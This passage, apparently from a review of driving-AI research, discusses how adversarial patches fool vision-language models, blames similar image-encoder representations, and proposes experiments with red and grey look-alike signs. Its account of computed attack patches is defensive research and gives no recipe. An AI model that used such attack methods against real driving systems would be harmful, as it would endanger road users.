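The pedestrian and the barrier were still in the scene, so the models had the information they needed to ignore the patch. Fernandez and colleagues attribute part of the problem to similarities between the models' image encoders, which convert pictures into numbers for the language model. Knowledge about the world can't help much if the encoder has given two different objects nearly the same numbers. Cultrera and colleagues found a similar overlap between green and red lights in their much smaller network.

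But a computed patch is a harder test than an ordinary look-alike, because an attacker adjusts the pattern until the model fails. Nobody designs a shop sign to resemble a red light in the model's internal representation, so a model that fails against the patch might still recognise the sign easily.

None of these eight studies inserts a free-standing red lamp, sign or balloon into a driving scene and measures whether the car stops, or places a green look-alike beside a real red light and counts violations. Researchers already have tools for such tests. Wong and colleagues can add a chosen image to a scene without changing the driving software, and Hu and colleagues can run the same scene with and without a lamp.

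A useful experiment would compare how often a car stops for a red sign and for a grey sign of the same shape in the same place, first on an open road and then at a green light. If the car stopped more often for the red sign, the colour would be the likely cause. Repeating the test with a green sign at a real red light would measure the more dangerous error, which is driving through the red light. An unlit copy of a signal head could show how much the shape contributes.
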